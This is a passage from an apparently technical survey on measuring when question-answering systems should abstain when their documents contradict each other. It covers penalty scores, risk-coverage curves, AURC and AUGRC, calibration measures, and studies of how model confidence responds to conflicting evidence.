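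A tester has to report both the false refusal rate and the missed refusal rate, because each measures only one kind of mistake. For example, a reader that never abstains has a false refusal rate of 0, even if it should have abstained on many questions. Recall adds no further information because it equals one minus the missed refusal rate.

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of questions as well as on the reader. If only 10 questions in 100 called for abstention and each reader's false and missed refusal rates stayed the same, Reader A's F1 would fall to about 53% and Reader B's to 33%, even though the two tied on the benchmark. An F1 from a test with many contradictions can therefore mislead an operator whose users mostly ask about settled facts.

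F1 also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. If Reader A had been wrong on all 67 answerable questions it attempted, its F1 would still be 62.5%, and the figures above it in the same column wouldn't change either.

Mean accuracy counts correct answers, but it treats a wrong answer to an answerable question and an unnecessary abstention as the same failure. It also gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their size, so a reader that always abstains scores 50%. Here, one correct abstention counts as much as 2.3 correct answers, because 30 questions call for abstention and 70 are answerable.

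The penalty score does not distinguish justified abstentions from unnecessary ones, since both earn 0, but it also doesn't need labels for which questions call for abstention. If a tester marks answers against the truth, a reader that guesses between two bare dates will sometimes gain a point by luck. Over many such questions, a reader that is right half the time breaks even at λ = 1 and loses points at any higher λ. The count-based measures don't offset lucky guesses in this way, so their accuracy depends on their labels.

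### Where the penalty comes from

Readers A and B tie at a penalty of about 1.3, so which one is better depends on whether an error does more or less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. We can't determine that from the test results.

An operator can work out λ from the intended use. Suppose a right answer saves an editor 10 minutes and a wrong one loses the editor 30 minutes to corrections. If an abstention takes none of the editor's time, λ is 3. If the editor spends 2 minutes reading an abstention, a right answer is 12 minutes better than an abstention and a wrong one is 28 minutes worse. The penalty is then 28/12, or about 2.3, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.7. A penalty that leaves out the time lost to abstentions therefore makes the reader abstain too often.

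Franc and colleagues point out that the calculation is harder when the losses from errors and abstentions have no common unit. A hospital cannot easily convert a harmful dose into minutes of staff time. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary target is acceptable as long as the question includes it. That is reasonable for testing whether a reader can adjust its caution. Choosing a reader for a particular job still requires an estimate of how much harm its errors will do there, even if it is only a rough one that places λ above or below the value at which the candidates tie.

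## Risk-coverage curves and the numbers that summarise them

The penalty rule scores a reader at one level of caution, set by λ. If the reader also attaches a confidence score to every answer, a tester can work out from a single run how it would perform at every level of caution. The reader answers all the questions, and the tester then calculates the error rate among the most confident answers, varying how many are kept. Plotting that error rate against the share of questions whose answers are kept gives a *risk-coverage curve*.

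### How a threshold traces the curve

Suppose a reader has answered n questions, and the system releases an answer only if its confidence is at least τ (tau). The curve plots two quantities:

- Coverage = (answers with confidence of at least τ) / n
- Selective risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least τ) / (answers with confidence of at least τ)

At the lowest threshold the system releases every answer, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is the ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold τ just above the least confident answer's score withholds that answer and gives a second point on the curve. The tester repeats this until only one answer is left.

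The table shows the risk-coverage curves for two rankings of the same six answers. In the first, the answers from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The second moves the first error to the top.

| Answers released | Coverage | Original ranking: answer added | Selective risk | Altered ranking: answer added | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
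| 2 | 33% | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | wrong | 33% | right | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | right | 25% | right | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | wrong | 40% | wrong | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | wrong | 50% | wrong | 50% |

The curve depends only on the order of the answers when ranked by confidence. Halving all the reader's confidence scores would change the thresholds but not the curve.

Some researchers plot accuracy among the released answers instead. This *coverage-accuracy curve* is the risk-coverage curve upside down, since accuracy is one minus selective risk. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) uses it for a RAG system called CoRM-RAG, on a question set designed to bring in biased evidence. Accuracy was 52.6% when the system answered everything, 62.0% at 80% coverage and 78.0% at 50% coverage. These figures imply that only about 15% of the least confident fifth of its answers were right, so its confidence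 scores helped identify errors. A standard scorer, which rates how well a document matches the question, had a nearly flat curve on the same questions, meaning that withholding its least confident answers hardly improved accuracy.

### Single points on the curve

An operator who knows how many errors are acceptable needs only one point on the risk-coverage curve. *Risk at fixed coverage* is the selective risk when the system answers a given share of questions, such as 80%. *Coverage at fixed accuracy* is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping accuracy at or above a target.

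*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applies these measures to a model that finds answers in a passage. The model was trained on one question set and tested on an equal mix of that set and an unfamiliar one. With its raw probabilities as confidence scores, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Those probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions, so errors there ranked above correct answers to familiar ones.

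They then trained a small separate model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the reader's five highest probabilities, and its training data included questions from a third set. Using its predictions as confidence scores changed only the order of the reader's answers, but raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 56%.

The reader's overall accuracy was about 60%. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first, so wrong ones can then be added until they make up a fifth of the total, giving a maximum coverage of 60/0.8 = 75% at 80% accuracy. The trained model therefore closed a little under a third of the gap between the raw probabilities and a perfect ranking. At 90% accuracy it closed less than a fifth of the gap, raising coverage from 21% to 29% when 67% was possible.

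The choice of accuracy target can decide how two rankings compare. In the six-answer example, both rankings allow 67% coverage at 75% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the original ranking allows 33% coverage and the altered one allows 0%.

### The area under the curve

To compare confidence scores without choosing a target, researchers usually calculate the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC. With n answers, it is the mean of the n selective risks, and lower is better. The original ranking has an AURC of (0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.247, and the altered ranking has one of 0.497. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random.

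An AURC is hard to interpret without two reference values. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.5 here. A perfect ranking, with all three right answers first, has an AURC of 0.192. The altered ranking's AURC is almost as bad as a random ranking's, although only one answer has moved far.

*Excess AURC* subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.056 for the original ranking and 0.306 for the altered one. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy so that only ranking quality is measured, but it doesn't fully succeed, according to research that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) cite in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses excess AURC to evaluate language models.

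Because AURC depends on the error rate, values from test sets of different difficulty aren't comparable. AURC also depends on the range of coverage included. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier comparison with no stated range, and so calculated AURC both over the full curve and only up to 73.7% coverage. For one model on a set of math problems, the earlier finding held only with the shortened curve.

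A good AURC also doesn't guarantee that abstaining helps at the coverage an operator wants. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific evidence that could support or contradict a claim. Their system breaks the claim into conditions, and a separate model scores how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each one. The system's confidence is the largest gap between the two scores on any essential condition.

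On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, GPT-5.2 was wrong 60.5% of the time at full coverage and 50.6% at 80% coverage. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six models had an AURC below their error rate, which suggests a useful ranking. Yet all six were wrong more often at 80% coverage than at full coverage. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 65.0% to 65.6%, for example, and GPT-4o-mini's from 51.5% to 56.0%. Any benefit from abstaining must have come at lower coverage.

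### Why confident errors dominate AURC

When answers are released one at a time in order of confidence, the most confident answer is in every released set. It makes up all of the first set, half of the second and a third of the third. With six answers, an error in that answer adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45 to the sum of the selective risks, or 0.408 to their mean. An error in the least confident answer affects only the final set, where it is one answer in six, so it adds 0.028 to the mean.

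Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the general rule in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is a weighted error rate, and in a large test the weight of an error approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. The average weight is 1. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and an error with higher confidence than 99% of the answers has a weight of 4.6.

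Traub and colleagues consider this weighting a flaw. Selective risk describes what happens after the system has decided to answer, so it is the right quantity at a single threshold. They argue that an average over thresholds should instead count the chance that any incoming question gets a wrong answer, including questions on which the system might abstain. They therefore divide by all the questions:

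- Generalized risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least τ) / n

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (*AUGRC*) is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over every level of coverage. For the original ranking, generalized risk is 0, 0, 0, 1/6, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 as coverage increases, and the area under the line joining these points is 0.153. For the altered ranking, the area is 0.208, so the change that doubled AURC raises AUGRC by about a third.

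| Rank of the error among six answers | Amount added to AURC | Amount added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.408 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Moving an error up one place in the ranking always adds the same amount to AUGRC, but it adds more to AURC the closer the error is to the top. This difference grows with the number of answers in the test. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 7.5 times as much to AURC as the average across all positions, compared with twice as much for AUGRC.

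AUGRC also has an exact link to accuracy and ranking quality:

- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Here AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random. The original ranking puts the right answer first in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, which gives an AUGRC of (1/9) × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.153. The altered ranking does so in 6 of 9, which gives 0.208. Improving either accuracy or the ranking always lowers AUGRC but doesn't always lower AURC.

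Traub and colleagues compared two methods for classifying small photographs and found that one had the worse AURC even though it was more accurate and better at ranking its answers. The cause was a handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets.

Mislabeled items are a particular concern when documents contradict each other, because people often disagree about whether a contradiction exists and how to respond to it. If a reader confidently gives the right answer to a mislabeled question, that answer counts as a high-confidence error, the kind that raises AURC most.

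*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends AURC's weighting because the most confident answers are the ones a system keeps releasing as the threshold rises. An error among them does more damage in a service that answers only when it is very sure. But an operator of such a service who knows the acceptable risk can measure coverage at that risk directly, which *SIEVES* (2026) says can be more relevant for deployment than AURC. AUGRC is the better summary for comparing confidence scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, and AURC is still useful for comparison with older results.

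Reporting AUGRC alongside AUROC adds no independent evidence when two confidence scores are compared on the same answers. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that accuracy is then equal, so the two metrics must rank the scores in the same order. The paper also found a case in which one confidence score did better over the whole curve but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, although neither difference was conclusive.

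Published AUGRC values also follow different conventions. Traub and colleagues multiply theirs by 1,000, while *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which uses AUGRC for language models, does not. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that averaging the n generalized risks, instead of joining the points with straight lines, adds 1/(2n²) for every error. In the six-answer example, this raises AUGRC from 0.153 to 0.194. The difference is tiny in a large test but can reverse a close comparison.

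### Ties and small samples

A reader that states its confidence as a number tends to use only a few values. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked a model to classify images of bowel tissue and state its confidence. The model used four distinct values, and more than 91% of pairs were tied.

When answers tie on confidence, their order is undefined, and a careless program may use the order in the file. Suppose the reader in the six-answer example states 90% for its first four answers, one of which is wrong, and 50% for the last two. The same reader then gets an AURC of 0.192, the value for a perfect ranking, if the file lists the error last among the four, and 0.497 if it lists the error first.

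The remedy is to average over all orders within each tied group. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the formula. If t answers with a errors come before a tied group of g answers with b errors, the expected selective risk after releasing j answers from the group is (a + jb/g)/(t + j). In the example, this gives 0.25 for each of the first four points and an AURC of 0.317. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) uses the same rule for a score with only three values and warns that sorting ties by correctness would understate the selective risk.

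Averaging makes the score fair, but it doesn't give the operator more thresholds. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tried to reach 75% accuracy on medical exam questions. For the version rewarded only for right answers, stated confidence was 100% so often that accuracy at the highest threshold was only 66.6%, and no threshold could reach the target. Rescaling the confidence scores made no difference, because it left the order and the ties in place.

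The probabilities the model assigns to its words can give a finer ranking, if the provider makes them available. Sinhal and colleagues found that these ranked answers much better than stated confidence, which was no better than chance. Asking the model for its three most likely answers, with a probability for each, also helped, but that gain did not clearly appear in a second model.

At low coverage, accuracy is hard to measure because there are few answers. Luo and colleagues also tested a version trained to state calibrated confidence. They chose its threshold on one set of 1,272 questions, where it was 81.0% accurate, and applied it to another 1,273, where accuracy was 72.2%, below the target. Coverage was about 1.5%, so these percentages represent 17 right answers out of 21 and 13 out of 18. One more right answer in the second set would have raised accuracy to 78%, so the apparent failure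 may be due to chance. The version that met the target in both sets answered only 38 questions in each.

AURC gives these unstable first points as much weight as the rest of the curve. *SIEVES* notes that in a small dataset, only a few answers can change the coverage at low risk, and it combines answers from repeated runs to reduce this noise. A tester can also report how many answers each point is based on, choose thresholds on a separate set of questions, and measure how far the resulting risk is from the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* averages that distance over a range of targets.

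### Readers that refuse in words

A full risk-coverage curve requires an answer and a confidence score for every question. A reader model that writes "the sources disagree, so I can't say" supplies neither, so its curve stops at the share of questions it answered.

Reader A from the previous section answered 82 of 100 questions and got 22 wrong, a selective risk of 26.8% at 82% coverage. Reader B answered 50 and got 8 wrong, a risk of 16% at 50% coverage. These two points don't show which reader judges its own answers better. Reader B's curve cannot go beyond 50% coverage, but if Reader A's answers came with confidence scores, the tester could keep its 50 most confident ones and compare the readers at that coverage.

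The tester could get the missing answers by forbidding refusals, but a new prompt may also change the answers the reader already gives. Sinhal and colleagues changed only the requested response format, from a ranked list of three classes to a probability for all nine, and accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points. They traced the loss to one sentence in the second prompt that forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer.

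Another option is to put the refusals last in the ranking and count them as errors, which is how Sinhal and colleagues handled responses without a usable score. Reader B refused 50 questions. With contradictory documents, 25 of these called for abstention, so any single answer would have been wrong and counting them as errors is exact. The other 25 had a right answer that the reader might have found, so counting them all as errors gives a worst case. Reader B's risk at full coverage would therefore lie between 33% and 58%, depending on how many of those 25 it would have got right.

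A tester who ranks unusable responses last should separate the improvement due to that placement from any due to the confidence scores. Sinhal and colleagues found that the nine-class format appeared to rank answers better than chance once they put its unusable responses last, but all of the measurable gain came from the placement and none from the confidence scores.

Many current tests avoid the problem by treating each reader as a single point. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models available only through their providers' interfaces. It scored every answer 1 and every refusal 0, because internal confidence was hard to obtain and asking for a stated figure might have changed the models' behavior. An area calculated from such scores reflects when the models answered, but not which of their answers deserved more trust.

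### Questions with no single right answer

Kamath and colleagues distinguish between questions that nobody could answer from the given passage and questions that a particular reader would get wrong. Selective prediction normally concerns only the second kind, and every question in their test had an answer. Contradictory documents also produce the first kind, such as the 30 questions on which Readers A and B should have abstained. Any single answer to such a question counts as an error, however confident the reader is.

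This limits the curve that any reader can achieve. Let u be the share of such questions and a the reader's accuracy on the rest. If the reader answers everything, its overall accuracy is (1 − u) × a. Its highest possible coverage at a target accuracy is this overall accuracy divided by the target, up to 100%. The table applies this to a reader that is right on 80% of the questions with a single right answer and has a perfect confidence ranking.

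| Share with no single right answer | Error rate at full coverage | Highest coverage at 80% accuracy | Lowest possible AURC | Lowest possible AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 40% | 75% | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.233 | 0.180 |

For a large test, the best possible AURC is e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate at full coverage. It is eleven times higher in the last row than in the first, although the reader is equally good in all three rows. Two AURC values from tests of contradictory documents are therefore comparable only if the tests contain the same share of these questions. A test maker should publish the best possible AURC alongside the score.

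The table also assumes that confidence is lowest on questions the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose instead that a quarter of the questions have no single right answer and the reader is just as confident on them as on the others. Answers to these questions then make up about a quarter of the released answers at every threshold. If the system releases the 40 most confident answers out of 100, about 10 are errors on these questions, even if the other 30 answers are all right. Selective risk stays at 25% or more, so the reader can't reach 80% accuracy at any coverage. With a perfect ranking, the same answers could have reached 80% accuracy at 75% coverage.

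A single curve doesn't show the cause of such a failure, because it mixes wrong answers to questions that have a right answer with answers that the reader should never have given. To separate the two, the tester can report coverage and selective risk on questions with a right answer, and the missed refusal rate on the rest, at each threshold. The tester can also end the curve early, for example at 75% coverage if a quarter of the questions have no right answer. A system that answers more than that must be making errors, so its performance beyond that point has little practical interest. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when part of the range is irrelevant.

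Ordinary curves also give no credit for justified abstentions, which only lower coverage. Lei and colleagues built a curve that rewards them. Half of their 15,000 questions call for refusal, and refusing one of these earns 1 point, the same as correctly answering one of the others. An unnecessary refusal loses 2 points, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on how much harm it could do. At each level of coverage, they replace the lower-scored responses with abstentions and calculate the average points. They then rescale the area under the curve so that 1 is the best possible result.

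Under this scoring, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.823 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.730. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly (75.0% against 61.7%), but it refused only 62.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash's lead is due in large part to the even split between the two kinds of question. In ordinary use, far fewer questions should be refused, so GPT-5.6 Sol's higher accuracy on answerable questions would matter more.

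Like the penalty rule, risk-coverage curves cannot represent an answer that presents several sides. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates a system that decides which medical claims its documents support. On the development questions, the full system selected 96.2% of the important claims at a risk of 1.0%, while a version that used only thresholds selected 98.7% at a risk of 4.2%. The paper treats these figures as supplementary because they don't measure whether the system told the user about conflicting evidence.

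## Whether confidence falls when the documents disagree

A confidence threshold can filter out contradictory evidence only if contradictions lower the reader's confidence. Researchers have tested this by comparing a reader's confidence on the same question with and without a contradiction, and by measuring calibration separately on contradictory documents.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

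The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign.
3. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

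The *Brier score* doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a reader answers 100 questions. The documents agree on 80 of them, and the reader gets 72 of those right (90%). The documents contradict each other on the other 20, and the reader gets 8 of those right (40%). Its overall accuracy is 80%. The table compares three ways it could state its confidence.

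| Stated confidence | ECE, all 100 | Brier score, all 100 | ECE, the 20 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 90% if the documents agree, 40% if not | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the second row, the reader is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't react to contradictions. Its confidence is 10 points too low when the documents agree and 40 points too high when they don't, and the two errors cancel because all the answers fall in the same bin. This lowers the reader's score when it has to decide whether to answer. With a penalty of λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so it answers every question and scores 0.20 per question. The reader in the third row abstains on the 20 contradictions and scores 0.48.

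The Brier score distinguishes the last two rows but doesn't show what improved. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure calibration when documents disagree, a tester therefore has to calculate ECE on only the questions whose documents disagree, as in the last column.

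ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Some researchers use ten bins of equal width, some use fifteen, and some put an equal number of answers in each bin, so ECE values are best compared within a study.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The familiar confidence scores are *answer probability* (the probabilities of the answer's words, multiplied together), *stated confidence* and the prediction of a separately trained *calibrator*. Researchers also use two others:

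- *Agreement among repeated samples* is how often the same answer comes back when the tester asks the question several times with some randomness.
- *Document disagreement* is a score that a program calculates from the answers that the individual documents support.

Of the five scores, only document disagreement compares the documents directly. A calibrator's score reflects a contradiction only if the calibrator learned to detect contradictions in training. The other three scores change only if the contradiction changes the reader model's output.

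### The first measurements

This line of work began with Chen and colleagues in 2022. Their main reader had 770 million parameters. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They kept those that the reader had answered correctly and whose answer was an entity such as a person, place or date.

On average, 16.7 of the 100 retrieved passages contained the answer for Natural Questions and 21.5 for TriviaQA. The researchers replaced the answer in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those passages with a random answer of the same type. For example, they changed the year in a passage about a football team's 1995 division title to 1936. The table shows how often confidence fell.

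| Supporting passages altered | Natural Questions, answer probability | Natural Questions, calibrator | TriviaQA, answer probability | TriviaQA, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.2% | 57.1% | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 70.4% | 79.9% |
| 75% | 49.9% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| 100% | 52.2% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.6% |

On Natural Questions, answer probability was about as likely to rise as to fall, whatever share of the passages was altered. It fell more often on TriviaQA, but the figures count any fall, however small. They also stay high when every supporting passage has been altered and the passages agree again. The reader model may have been reacting more to an implausible answer than to disagreement.

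These figures are probably the reader's confidence in whichever answer it gave, although the researchers label them as confidence in the correct answer. That label doesn't seem to fit the last row, because the reader almost never gave the correct answer once every passage had changed.

One reason for the weak reaction is that the reader relied on a few passages. When the researchers altered every supporting passage except the three it attended to most, it still gave the original answer on 69% of the Natural Questions items. Contradictions elsewhere in the input were therefore unlikely to affect its confidence.

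Chen and colleagues then tried to train calibrators that would abstain on contradictions. Each calibrator received the reader's answer probability and a summary of its internal representation of the input. For every question there were two sets of passages, the original one and a contradictory one, and the calibrator was supposed to abstain only on the second. The researchers created contradictions in three ways:

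- *Swapped entities:* half of the supporting passages gave a random wrong answer.
- *AmbigQA:* the second answer was right under another reading of the question, and came with its own retrieved passages.
- *SituatedQA:* the passages came from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia, between which the answer had changed.

| Calibrator trained on | Swapped entities | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | Ordinary questions |
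|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Swapped entities | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| AmbigQA | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| SituatedQA | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% | 64.6% |

The researchers describe these figures as the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain. But a calibrator that always answered would score 50% on an evenly split test, and many of the scores are far lower. The first three columns almost certainly count only the contradictory sets, in which case they show the share of contradictions on which the calibrator abstained. A calibrator that always abstained would then score 100%. The last column gives some reassurance that this didn't happen, because the reader was right on about 52% of the ordinary questions, so always abstaining would have scored about 48% there.

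The calibrator trained on swapped entities detected nearly all contradictions of that kind but only 13.6% of those in AmbigQA, presumably because it had learned to spot an out-of-place name or date. The calibrator trained on AmbigQA's more realistic examples transferred better, detecting 79.8% of the SituatedQA contradictions with about a seventh as much training data.

Training on all three kinds together gave the best average over the four columns, 72.5%. But this calibrator caught far fewer AmbigQA contradictions than the one trained on AmbigQA alone. About 85% of its training data had swapped entities, so it may have learned too little from the other two kinds.

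### Agreement among repeated samples

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether repeated sampling measures confidence better than answer probability when a question has several readings. They took the most likely answer from PaLM, a Google language model, then sampled ten more and used the share that matched it as the confidence score. An answer counted as right if it fitted any reading of the question.

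On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, this score had an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.316 for answer probability. It also let the model answer 26.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, up from 17.4%. On unambiguous questions, the ECE gap was much smaller (0.103 against 0.141). Sampling takes ten times as much computation, though five samples gave most of the benefit.

PaLM had no documents in this test, and a document can make sampled answers agree more without making them more reliable. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) measured several uncertainty scores based on probability and repeated sampling, with and without a document in the input. One score roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Llama 2 7B on one question set, it fell from 4.25 without a document to 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with a relevant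 one.

Average uncertainty also fell when the model stuck to a wrong answer that the document contradicted, although it should have risen. Soudani and colleagues assumed that the documents were true and didn't contradict each other, so their results concern conflicts between a document and the model's answer. Still, a score that falls when text is added is a poor candidate for detecting that two texts disagree.

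Disagreement among samples is also harder to interpret when a question has several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that such questions raise uncertainty scores even for correct answers, because the samples are spread over valid alternatives. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect, because models settled on one reading and looked confident. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty scores, all of which predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. Telling the system which questions were ambiguous improved the predictions.

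Low agreement is therefore ambiguous evidence when documents contradict each other, because the same score can call for different responses. If samples are split between two meanings of "CI", the reader should give both, but if they are split between two unsupported dates, it may need to abstain.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the only score that ordinary users see, and in small models it barely changes when documents contradict each other. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one passage that supported the right answer, and its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.093 over four question sets. When they added two passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that supported wrong answers, ECE rose to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on the position of the correct passage. Adding two irrelevant passages instead raised it only to about 0.16.

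The model's average confidence stayed about the same when the false passages were added, so the rise in ECE came from lost accuracy. Confidence also became less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.68 to between 0.43 and 0.60. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

A model can detect a contradiction without lowering its stated confidence. In one example, three passages named three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. The model's reasoning mentioned the conflict, but it picked a wrong planet with a stated confidence of 80%. After training on about 2,000 examples, its stated confidence was 10%.

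Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose that when passages contradict each other, a reader should give the same answer, with the same confidence, as it would have given with no documents. This rule is simple to test, but following it means ignoring a lot of evidence. One false passage among ten would make the reader disregard the other nine, even if those nine came from independent and reliable sources.

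### Contradictory medical evidence

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of answer probability. It tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question comes with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Confidence was the probability of the model's chosen answer when only "yes" and "no" were allowed, so the minimum was 50%. The table gives averages over the six models.

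| Documents in the input | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 | 0.230 |

Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered confidence, but by less than it lowered accuracy. When the incorrect page came second, average confidence fell by 4.8 points and accuracy by 9.1. When it came first, confidence fell by 6.0 points and accuracy by 20.2. Adding the correct page to the incorrect one changed average confidence by less than a point in either order, even though the input now contained a contradiction.

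The models differed widely around these averages. Qwen3.5-9B lost 10.4 points of confidence and 10.9 points of accuracy when the incorrect page came second, and 10.7 and 13.0 points when it came first. Its ECE was at most 0.035 in both orders, so its answer probability responded to contradictions about as it should. Qwen3-4B lost at most 1.7 points of confidence, while its accuracy fell by up to 22 points. Even Qwen3.5-9B was badly overconfident when it was given only the incorrect page, with an accuracy of 36.5% and an ECE of 0.435. Its confidence responded to disagreement between pages, and without outside knowledge it could not be expected to detect an error in a single page.

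Changing the order of the pages changed the answer for 18.6% of the questions on average. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second, with nearly 100% confidence both times. Repeated samples from either order alone would almost always agree, so they would not reveal the problem. Running the reader once in each order would reveal it with one extra call. Han and colleagues measured these reversals but did not turn them into a confidence score.

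The best document order seems to depend on the setup. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first, and Llama 3.1 8B also had a lower ECE in that order (0.145 against 0.232). In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, which used three passages and both open-ended and yes-or-no answers, the same model had its lowest ECE when the correct passage came last. An operator therefore can't rely on a general rule for ordering documents.

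Han and colleagues also built a *conflict-aware abstention score*, which combines confidence with the estimated risk that the answer is wrong despite high confidence:

- Score = ½ × confidence − ½ × estimated risk

A simple statistical model estimates the risk from the reader's probabilities and numerical summaries of the question and the documents. The system answers the questions with the lowest estimated risk. When the incorrect page came first, this was more accurate than using confidence alone, by 3.6 points at 75% coverage, 10.4 at 50% and 14.4 at 25%. With only the incorrect page, the gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points. Each model was tested on 184 questions, so the figures at 25% coverage are based on about 46 answers per model.

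Despite its name, the score does not detect contradictions. The researchers trained a separate risk model for each condition, and every question has a contradiction when both pages are in the input. The risk model for that condition therefore learned which contradictory questions the reader gets wrong. That is useful, but an operator would first have to know which condition a question belongs to and have labeled answers for that condition.

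### Scores that compare the documents

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that measures disagreement before the reader model answers. A small language model reads each of five retrieved passages and assigns support to the candidate answers, leaving some unassigned if the passage is unclear. The system merges different wordings of the same answer, then combines the passages one at a time. Its uncertainty is the amount of support left unassigned at the end. The system answers if uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and abstains if it is 0.65 or higher.

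The important choice is what happens to conflicting support. Suppose one passage gives 0.8 of its support to April 4 and leaves 0.2 unassigned, and another does the same for May 30. The calculation is as follows:

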